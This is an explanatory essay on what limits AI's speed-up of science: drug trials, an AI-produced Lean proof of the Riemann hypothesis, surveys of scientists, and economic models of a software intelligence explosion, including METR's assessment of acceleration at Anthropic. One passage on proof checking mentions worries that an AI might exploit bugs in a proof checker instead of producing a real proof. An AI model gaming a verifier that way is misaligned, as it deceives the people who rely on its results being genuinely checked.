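Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease, is among the most advanced drugs for which AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for safety testing. In a phase II trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 less. The result is encouraging, but the highest-dose group was tiny. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that came partly out of computer simulation, was further along by the end of 2025, when its maker, Takeda, reported success in phase III. Regulators had approved neither drug by then.

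Testing more molecules in the laboratory may not help much if the tests poorly predict what happens in people. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models drug discovery as a series of filters. In the model, raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the outcome in patients by 0.1 could help as much as running ten or even a hundred times as many tests. This could partly explain Eroom's law, the steady rise in the cost of developing new drugs. It also suggests that AI would do more good by improving the tests than by using robots to run more of the existing ones.

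### Which delays could shrink

Some of the 11.5 years is needed because diseases progress slowly. In the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, nearly 1,800 people took the drug or a placebo for 18 months, after which the two groups differed by 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. A few weeks of treatment would have revealed no difference, however many people took part, and ageing is even slower than the disease.

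An early sign that a drug works can shorten this wait, as lower blood pressure does for some heart drugs. But early signs can mislead. In the late 1980s, a large American trial tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Doctors expected the drugs to save lives, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than patients who did not. Researchers usually have to compare an early sign with what eventually happens to patients before they can trust it. The first treatments for a slow disease therefore tend to take the longest to test, and later ones can be tested faster using the signs that proved reliable. No early measurement of ageing has yet been shown to be reliable in this way.

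Statistics cause a different kind of delay. Suppose that a trial compares the rate of heart attacks in two equal groups, and that h is the rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. With the usual standards of evidence (a 5% risk of a false positive and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of heart attacks the trial has to record is about

42 / (ln h)²

If the drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, h is 0.75 and the trial needs to record about 508 heart attacks, but if the drug prevents half, the trial needs only about 88. This is why Amodei expects stronger drugs to make trials faster.

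The formula requires a number of heart attacks, not a number of years. If 5% of participants have one each year, researchers can collect 508 by following 2,000 people for about five years or 10,000 people for about one. This delay therefore comes mostly from limited throughput, and more money and volunteers can shorten it as long as the drug starts working soon enough. Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine trial enrolled more than 43,000 people and recorded enough cases (170) in less than four months.

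The rest of the delay is large and comes from rules, recruitment and organisation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes phase I studies as lasting several months, yet drugs spend an average of 2.3 years in that phase. Much of the extra time goes to designing studies, raising money, signing up hospitals and deciding what to do next. In rentosertib's phase II trial, patients took the drug for only 12 weeks, but more than a year passed between the first dose and the first results.

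The British RECOVERY trial shows how much delay people can remove from a clinical trial. In March 2020 it enrolled its first COVID-19 patient nine days after its organisers drafted the plan. By mid-June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. The trial had unusual advantages, including hospitals full of patients with the same disease, a drug that doctors already knew to be safe, and an outcome that was clear within 28 days.

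The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues in its *Clinical Trial Abundance* project that simpler rules and better-organised trials could speed up ordinary drug development too. The FDA moved a little in this direction in 2025, when it began offering to review some high-priority drugs in one to two months instead of ten to twelve.

Some rules that slow experiments exist for good reasons, though. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 within a couple of hours of one another, and all six suffered organ failure. In trials of risky new drugs, researchers now usually treat one person first and wait before treating the next. Institutions impose this delay, but it is needed because the human body takes time to react.

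Suppose that animal tests still take a year and phase I six months, but that every later trial finds its patients within three months and regulators decide in two months. A drug whose benefit shows after three months of treatment could then complete phases II and III in six months each. It would reach patients after 32 months in total. A drug that must be shown to prevent a disease over five years would take about seven and a half years, even if phase II needed only an early sign that it worked.

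For the fast-acting drug, then, most of today's 11.5 years depends on choices and organisation. The preventive drug would still require five years of waiting, however well everyone worked. If it fails in phase III and the company only then starts testing a replacement, the wait begins again. AI could help by supplying several good candidates at the start, so that researchers can test them at the same time.

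## How AI has changed sciences with and without laboratory work

If physical experiments limit how fast discoveries are made, AI should speed up mathematics, which needs no experiments, sooner and more than biology or chemistry. By late 2026 it had done so, though the need for laboratory work is only one possible reason for the difference.

### Network records and 372 families of results

DeBardeleben gives an example from graph theory, the mathematics of networks. The degree–diameter problem is to find the most nodes a network can have, given limits on how many links each node has (the degree) and how many steps apart any two nodes are (the diameter). With limits of three links and two steps, the answer is ten: one node, its three neighbours, and two more neighbours for each of those. For most larger limits nobody knows the answer, so mathematicians keep a public table of 126 entries showing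 the largest networks found so far.

The table's log lists 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, nearly five a week, which changed 80 of the 126 entries. The burst coincides with the arrival of AI-assisted search, but DeBardeleben cautions that the history for earlier years is incomplete and that the log does not show that AI was the cause. Each record also counts equally, whether the new network is one node larger than the previous one or twice its size.

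AI can search for such networks by fast trial and error. One program proposes a network, another counts its nodes and measures the distances between them, and the resulting score guides the next attempt. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses the same cycle to look for better algorithms. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method of the previous 56 years.

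In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. They came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had given about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of the results came from a single prompt. No laboratory science has produced anything comparable. However, the total is a poor measure of how much mathematics advanced, because open problems range from famous to obscure, and DeBardeleben warns that results without a computer-checked proof may contain errors.

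### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he released on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are spread out. Many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their field.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The proof was much harder to produce than OpenAI's results. Torres describes months of repeated work in which an expert guided the AI.

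Volunteers checked the proof in about a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. Experts had already checked that the Lean version of the hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. By comparison, referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture (about the densest way to stack spheres) and ended up only 99% certain that it was correct.

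Such fast checking took preparation. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this without being asked to, but the Lean community encouraged more independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote one whose correctness has a formal proof. These improvements were all software, whereas a biologist who needs better checks may have to build a new instrument.

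Understanding the proof will take much longer. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years. DeBardeleben sees the same problem in OpenAI's collection. As results multiply, the slow work becomes formalising, reviewing and correcting them, and absorbing them into the rest of mathematics.

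So even a field without laboratories has a bottleneck, though how much it matters depends on who uses the results. Mathematicians may need years to learn from the new proof, but an AI can use a verified theorem in its next proof whether or not anyone understands why it is true. A biologist's hypothesis has to be tested before an AI can rely on it in the same way.

### Which fields use AI most

Mathematics could be a special case, but there is also data on other fields. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) is based on about 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September. Park's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, breaks these down by field. Computer science has 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of the research sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Mathematicians and statisticians also used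 Claude more than expected from their share of researchers, while chemists and medical researchers used it less.

The pattern is similar within fields. Gathering data takes up an estimated 28.6% of research time, but only 11.5% of sessions with the ordinary Claude interface were about it. Researchers hardly used Claude for most physical tasks. Exceptions include robotics, where use was high even though the work involves machines.

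Because AI use does not by itself show progress, Anthropic's economists also modelled how much more research each field could produce. In statistics and computer science, current AI could roughly double output. If AI automated every step that is not physical, output could rise up to 15 or 16 times. In Amdahl's formula, a limit of 16 means that about 6% of the work stays at its old speed. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

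The economists present these as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts. The model also assumes that physical steps stay slow, so its lower figures for laboratory sciences are not independent evidence that experiments slow those sciences. The usage data are better evidence, though a language model sorted the sessions by field and task. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, it identified the field correctly 83% of the time and the task 69% of the time.

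### What scientists report

The broadest study so far comes from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined three sources:

- about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, Google's AI model, from which they picked out scientific work
- an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, such as AlphaFold
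- a survey of more than 600 scientists

*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) found that scientists use general AI models such as Gemini for help with analysis, programming and writing, and specialised models to make predictions within a field. Data analysis and modelling made up 42% of the scientific interactions with Gemini, and communicating research another 14%. The paper also cites figures from OpenAI in which generating ideas and hypotheses accounted for only 7% of research requests to ChatGPT.

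Nearly half of the surveyed scientists used AI every day. The average reported saving was nearly seven hours a week, most of which went back into research. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) points out that this average covers only people who reported a net saving. They made up about three quarters of the sample, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese article on the study. For someone with a 40-hour week, saving seven hours means finishing the same work in 33, which is about 1.2 times as fast. That is a useful gain, but far below the tenfold speedup needed for a century of progress in a decade.

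The survey also asked what now holds research back. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports the answers from 637 scientists in the United States and Britain:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Main bottleneck has moved to a later stage of research in the past two years | 43.5% |
| Backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% |
| Spend more than a tenth of the time AI saves on checking its output | 89% of those who save time |
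| Spend more than a quarter of it on checking | 46% of those who save time |

The first two answers are what Kelly and DeBardeleben would expect, but most respondents did not report a growing backlog. DeepTech also reports that physical experiments and data collection were the most common main constraint, but only 24% of scientists named them, and only 30% in the physical sciences and engineering.

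A growing backlog isn't necessarily a problem either. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a month will probably learn more if it has a hundred good ones to choose from than if it has only ten. If the extra ideas are poor, the longer list just takes more time to sort. In an interview with Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu acknowledged that the study did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

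AI may also be changing which questions scientists choose. About half of the scientists in the study said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work. If so, some of the time AI saves goes to less ambitious research, a loss that counting the hours saved would not measure.

Checking involves different work in different fields. A quarter of seven hours is an hour and three quarters a week, which a programmer might spend reading code. In health and the life sciences, where scientists spent the largest share of their saved time on checking, it can require a laboratory test. Codreanu expects checking to take less time as models improve, but not to disappear, because clinical tests and repeated experiments are part of how science works.

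The survey figures are all scientists' own estimates, and people can be wrong about how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is a reason not to take the seven-hour figure literally. Hall also notes that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

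OpenAI's own data has a similar problem, because it comes from people who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 98% of the scientists who answered its survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study's record of what scientists did is more informative. On average, they followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests, to ask for an explanation, a check or a revision.

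### An enzyme system with no known function

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*. The agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a group of enzymes resembling CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that in early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, but did not allege deliberate copying.

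The search shows how quickly AI can go through data that other people have already collected. Biologists will have to make the enzymes and test them on DNA or in living cells to learn what they do. They could decide what to test first by guessing from similar enzymes.

The delay may mean little, because two weeks is a short time in biology and the function might turn out to be simple to establish. The history of CRISPR is mixed evidence. In 2005, about 18 years after biologists first noticed CRISPR, several groups compared sequences on computers and proposed that it protects bacteria against viruses. The idea took that long partly because biologists needed more sequences to compare. An experiment confirmed it in 2007. A fast AI with enough sequences might have saved much of the time before the proposal, but little of the roughly two years between the proposal and its confirmation.

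Anthropic seems to expect that it will need more experiments. According to DeepTech, Reuters reported in mid-September that the company had set up its own biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Laboratory work or ease of checking

With AI, mathematics has advanced much faster than biology, as the objection from physical experiments predicts. But answers in mathematics are also easier to check. Zitnik notes that a computer can often verify a proposed solution immediately and at almost no cost. An AI can therefore try thousands of answers and keep the ones that work, and developers can use the same checks to train better models.

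Philosophy helps separate the two explanations because it needs no laboratory, yet philosophers have no quick way to settle who is right. If experiments were the only obstacle, AI should be about as good at philosophy as at mathematics. But in METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also failed at designing AI evaluations, which needs no laboratory either.

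The opposite case is physical work with quick, clear results. Claude could run hundreds of experiments on QuEra's laser overnight because each one gave a measurement within minutes. Both cases suggest that AI makes the fastest progress where reliable answers come back quickly. Laboratory work is a common reason why answers are slow or unreliable, but not the only one.

Existing data also matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which mostly covers 2025, finds that the clearest breakthroughs were in fields with good stores of data, including structural biology, chemistry and materials science. All three depend on experiments. AlphaFold, for example, did so well because thousands of laboratories had already done the slow work of determining protein structures by experiment.

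In most of biology, it is hard to tell whether AI is limited by the need for experiments or by the difficulty of checking results, because checking a predicted protein means making it and testing it. The difference matters for forecasts. If experiments were the only limit, AI should soon speed up every field without them, as it has mathematics. If the difficulty of checking is also a limit, some of those fields may stay slow, while laboratory sciences with fast and reliable tests could speed up considerably.

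It is also too early to compare the fields fairly. Nearly all of the mathematical results above date from 2026, and a proof counts as soon as someone checks it. At the usual pace, a drug that an AI designs this year would reach patients in about 2038. Even if AI had already made drug discovery several times faster, the number of new medicines would not have risen yet.

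## Whether AI research is limited by its own experiments and data

AI research is an experimental science. Nobody can reliably tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work, so researchers train a model with it and measure the result. Many forecasters expect AI to take over this research early because it takes place on computers, but the experiments still run on physical chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and other runs that did not directly shape a public product.

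Whether a software-only intelligence explosion can happen depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and on whether AI can get the data it needs to learn to do research.

### When one input can replace another

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how strongly a buyer's mix of the two inputs responds to their relative prices. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to computing power. If σ is 2, a developer minimizing its costs will use 2² = 4 times as much computing power per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4 times as much, because computing power is a poor replacement for researchers.

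The same number determines what happens when one input becomes abundant. Let K be a developer's research compute and L its research labour, both starting at 1, and suppose that they matter equally. Research effort is then

F = (½ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and when σ is 0, it becomes the smaller of K and L. The table shows research effort when labour grows and compute stays at 1.

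| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

When the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input caps total output. The figures in the row for 0.5 match Amdahl's law for a project where thinking takes half the time, because the two formulas are then identical.

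### Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build this into an equation for progress in algorithms:

dA/dt = constant × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and F is research effort, as above. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects future progress. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so constant effort produces a falling percentage growth rate.

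Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, so L grows along with A. Whether growth then keeps accelerating depends on σ:

- **σ above 1:** φ + λ must be more than 1.
- **σ equal to 1:** φ + (1 − γ)λ must be more than 1, where γ is the weight of compute in research (½ in the formula above).
- **σ below 1:** φ alone must be more than 1.

If φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 (values chosen only for illustration), the three sums are 1.3, 0.9 and 0.5. An explosion therefore occurs only in the first case, although ideas are equally hard to find in all three.

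The last condition is very hard to meet. If the inputs are complements, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort no matter how many AIs are working, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. But if ideas did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Two answers from the same data

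Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as chips became cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 observations, each covering one developer in one year between 2014 and 2024. At their estimate of 2.58, staff and computing power are strong substitutes, and developers use about six times as much computing power per employee when wages double relative to the price of computing.

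They then tried a second version of the model, with near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw computing power. A method that helps a tiny AI model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers may have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best current ones, and those tests get bigger as the models do. In this version, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The theory rules out a negative elasticity, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

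The answers differ because raw computing power got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth, wages double, and the largest training runs become 100 times bigger, so an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much. Suppose also that developers spend a growing share of their budget on computing. If they want raw computing power, they are shifting spending toward an input that became cheaper, as buyers do when it can substitute for other inputs. If they want large experiments, they are shifting spending toward an input that became more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

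Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they applied one ratio to every developer in every year. The ratio came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. Using a fixed ratio assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments is constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their headcounts also include operations and product staff, and they pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

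The first estimate is also less robust than it looks. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when the price of computing is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but the condition for an explosion is much harder to meet below 1, and 0.89 is too close to 1 to say which side the true value is on. Both later worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests that a developer could get better evidence by giving its teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or at least by asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

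### Getting more from the same chips

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a persistent critic of the compute objection, argued in a 2025 post that a low elasticity is implausible because it would mean that unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers, thinking as fast as they liked, could make AI software improve only a few times faster. He expects such researchers to find ways around the shortage of compute, for example by learning more from small experiments.

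In Whitfill and Wu's second model, if researchers can predict the behaviour of a large AI model from tests a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many useful tests. But a one-time gain of that size does not change the conditions for an explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones, so that the useful tests kept shrinking relative to the models. More efficient algorithms are not enough by themselves, because they improve the experiments and the final training runs in the same proportion.

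Some new algorithms work better only in models trained with more computing power and data. In a 2026 article for Forethought, Davidson concedes that algorithms might have improved only half as fast if training compute had stayed constant, and that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Halving the rate would lower Forethought's central estimate of the return on software research from 1.2 to 0.6, well below the threshold of 1.

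There is some evidence for a discount of about that size. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms for the first stage of training became 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times as efficient for the largest. Efficiency therefore doubled a little less than half as often for small models. A software-only explosion would start with today's large models, so the rate for small ones may be too pessimistic. Still, this problem is more serious for forecasts of an explosion than Whitfill and Wu's estimates are, because it applies even if labour and computing power are good substitutes.

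Even if this limit blocks a software-only explosion, AI will keep improving, because the world's AI computing capacity is still more than doubling every year. Progress would then depend on the supply of chips.

### What the 2026 models add

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ. They ask how strong the whole loop is, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The loop has three links, and progress accelerates by itself if their product is more than 1:

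(algorithmic progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress)

They use 1 for the first link, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, and 6.5 for the third, based on how scores rise with computing power. The middle link must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

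Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point gain in a model's score has added no more than about 9% to productivity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, since 4^(1/16) is 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which the benefit was growing, so the latest points may have added more.

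An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can easily improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole only 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to it add little. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

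*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) separates two kinds of improvement. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, and greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the tasks AI can already do. An explosion needs both, because without capability gains the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and without efficiency gains a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

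Each return has to be above 1, as with Forethought's estimate. Tadepalli puts the return on capability at 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew their inputs at random from plausible ranges, though Tadepalli cautions that this share is not a probability. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ tenfold. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

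The model deliberately leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. Its 49% figure therefore applies only if AI thinking can replace human thinking and experiments are not the bottleneck. Including a shortage of experiments in the model could only lower the figure.

### Whether AI can learn to do research

AI also needs data, and today's models have low sample efficiency, meaning they need a lot of data to learn a skill. Davidson estimates that language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever takes in. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which needed vastly more practice.

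Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, which researches AI governance, told Transformer that this will slow the AI research that would drive an intelligence explosion, because AI needs data to master that research too. Researchers need "taste", a sense of which ideas are worth testing. They also have to coordinate dozens of projects and keep enormous computing clusters running. They learn these skills on the job and write little down. Some of what an AI would have to know also depends on studies that nobody has run, so even an AI that could learn from few examples would lack some of the examples it needs.

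Reed doubts that developers could record the missing experience quickly. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he expects that collecting enough data to begin would take months, the first attempt at training would fail, and learning how to use this kind of data would take more time. He thinks such delays would lengthen the explosion by several years.

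The TSMC example does little to support Reed's argument against a software-only explosion, which wouldn't require AI to make chips. AI developers also own detailed records of their own research. Research taste is a better example for Reed's argument. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much worse at judging which goals to pursue. That gap may be closing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared people's decisions about AI research with Claude's. Models released in 2025 did better than people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic designed the test and ran it on its own models.

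Developers can create some of the missing data by building practice environments, in which an AI attempts a task repeatedly and a program scores the results. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds these environments for leading developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts severely limits this work. For example, to teach a model to resist a certain kind of attack, the company needs some of the world's few top specialists in that kind of attack.

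### Davidson's answer on data

In the 2026 article, Davidson discusses four ways a shortage of data might stop an intelligence explosion and concludes that none of them would.

The most obvious limit is that AI might need millions of recorded examples of every job. Davidson replies that it would need them only with today's learning methods, which AI researchers would improve. He accepts the common criticism that trained models cope badly with unfamiliar tasks, but argues that learning methods transfer much better than the models they produce. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, the method used to train it, learned both games. Engineers designed the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images and sound. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it to learn string theory.

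A thousand people recording their work for four months could provide about 300 years of experience for a method that learns as efficiently as humans do. Davidson expects AI to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

A second worry is that past progress relied on ever more training data. Davidson answers that better software, by definition, achieves the same results with less computing power and data, and that researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

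The other two problems are harder, and Davidson accepts that both would slow AI down:

- **No better examples to copy.** Developers now improve their data by paying experts. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. This is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but it takes more thinking and more computing power.
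- **No textbooks on new methods.** Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invents a replacement, the next AI will have little to learn from beyond the inventor's own account. An AI that matched human researchers on old methods might fall behind them on its own inventions.

Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of an explosion. The key claim is that they make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If every step takes 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half. The second step is still four times as fast as the first, so progress accelerates.

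That is correct for a proportional handicap, but not for a fixed wait, as the earlier example with three months of physical work in every generation showed. The table continues Davidson's example, with each step taking a quarter as long as the one before. It compares a 50% handicap with a fixed two-month wait, which lengthens the first step by the same amount.

| Step | No handicap (months) | Every step 50% longer | Every step two months longer |
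|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.38 | 2.25 |
| Fourth | 0.06 | 0.09 | 2.06 |
| First ten steps together | 5.3 | 8 | 25.3 |

The effect of a data shortage therefore depends on the kind of delay it causes. An AI should take less time to think up better examples as it gets faster, which supports Davidson. Recording people at work for months, as in Reed's example, takes the same time however clever the AI is. If AI needs such recordings only once, after it has mastered research, they delay its effect on the economy but not the explosion. But if each new generation has to try its ideas in the world and wait for the results, the delay recurs and limits how fast the explosion can go.

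Davidson's argument also assumes that the handicap stays the same at every step, but it might grow as AI moves further from anything people have written about. In this example, a handicap that quadrupled with every step would cancel the acceleration.

A reader's comment under the article argues that to keep choosing good experiments in a fast-changing field, a researcher has to learn from a few recent results, which AI is bad at. AI might therefore need roughly human sample efficiency before an explosion could begin, whereas Davidson expects the explosion to produce that efficiency. Davidson thinks AI can make up for this weakness with its greater speed, knowledge and numbers.

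Davidson and Reed disagree less than they seem to about the period before an explosion. Davidson agrees that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there are far fewer records of good research judgement than of good code.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether these bottlenecks already matter comes from inside the companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

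They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

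Other causes can produce an acceleration of this size. Epoch AI found that on three of its four measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models had. Developers had changed how they trained and ran their models around that time, and AI was not yet doing much of the research.

Readers can't check METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI this time. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also removed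 the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check that conclusion either.

Anthropic's public wording of an earlier estimate hid how close the figure was to 2. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

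### How much of the doubling came from AI

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure to estimate how much AI is helping researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If the two had been contributing equally and only algorithmic progress sped up, it would have to triple in speed for the overall rate of improvement to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

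Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes they matter equally and σ is 1, so research effort grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up good ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

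If this is right, experiments and training compute already limit AI research a great deal, since ten times the labour has only doubled the pace. Davidson's rough calculation for a similar stage gives almost the same result, with ten times the labour making software improve about three times as fast and AI as a whole about twice as fast. But it would also mean that the shortage of experiments is less severe than some critics believe. If σ were 0.5 and the inputs mattered equally, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so it could not make algorithms improve three times as fast.

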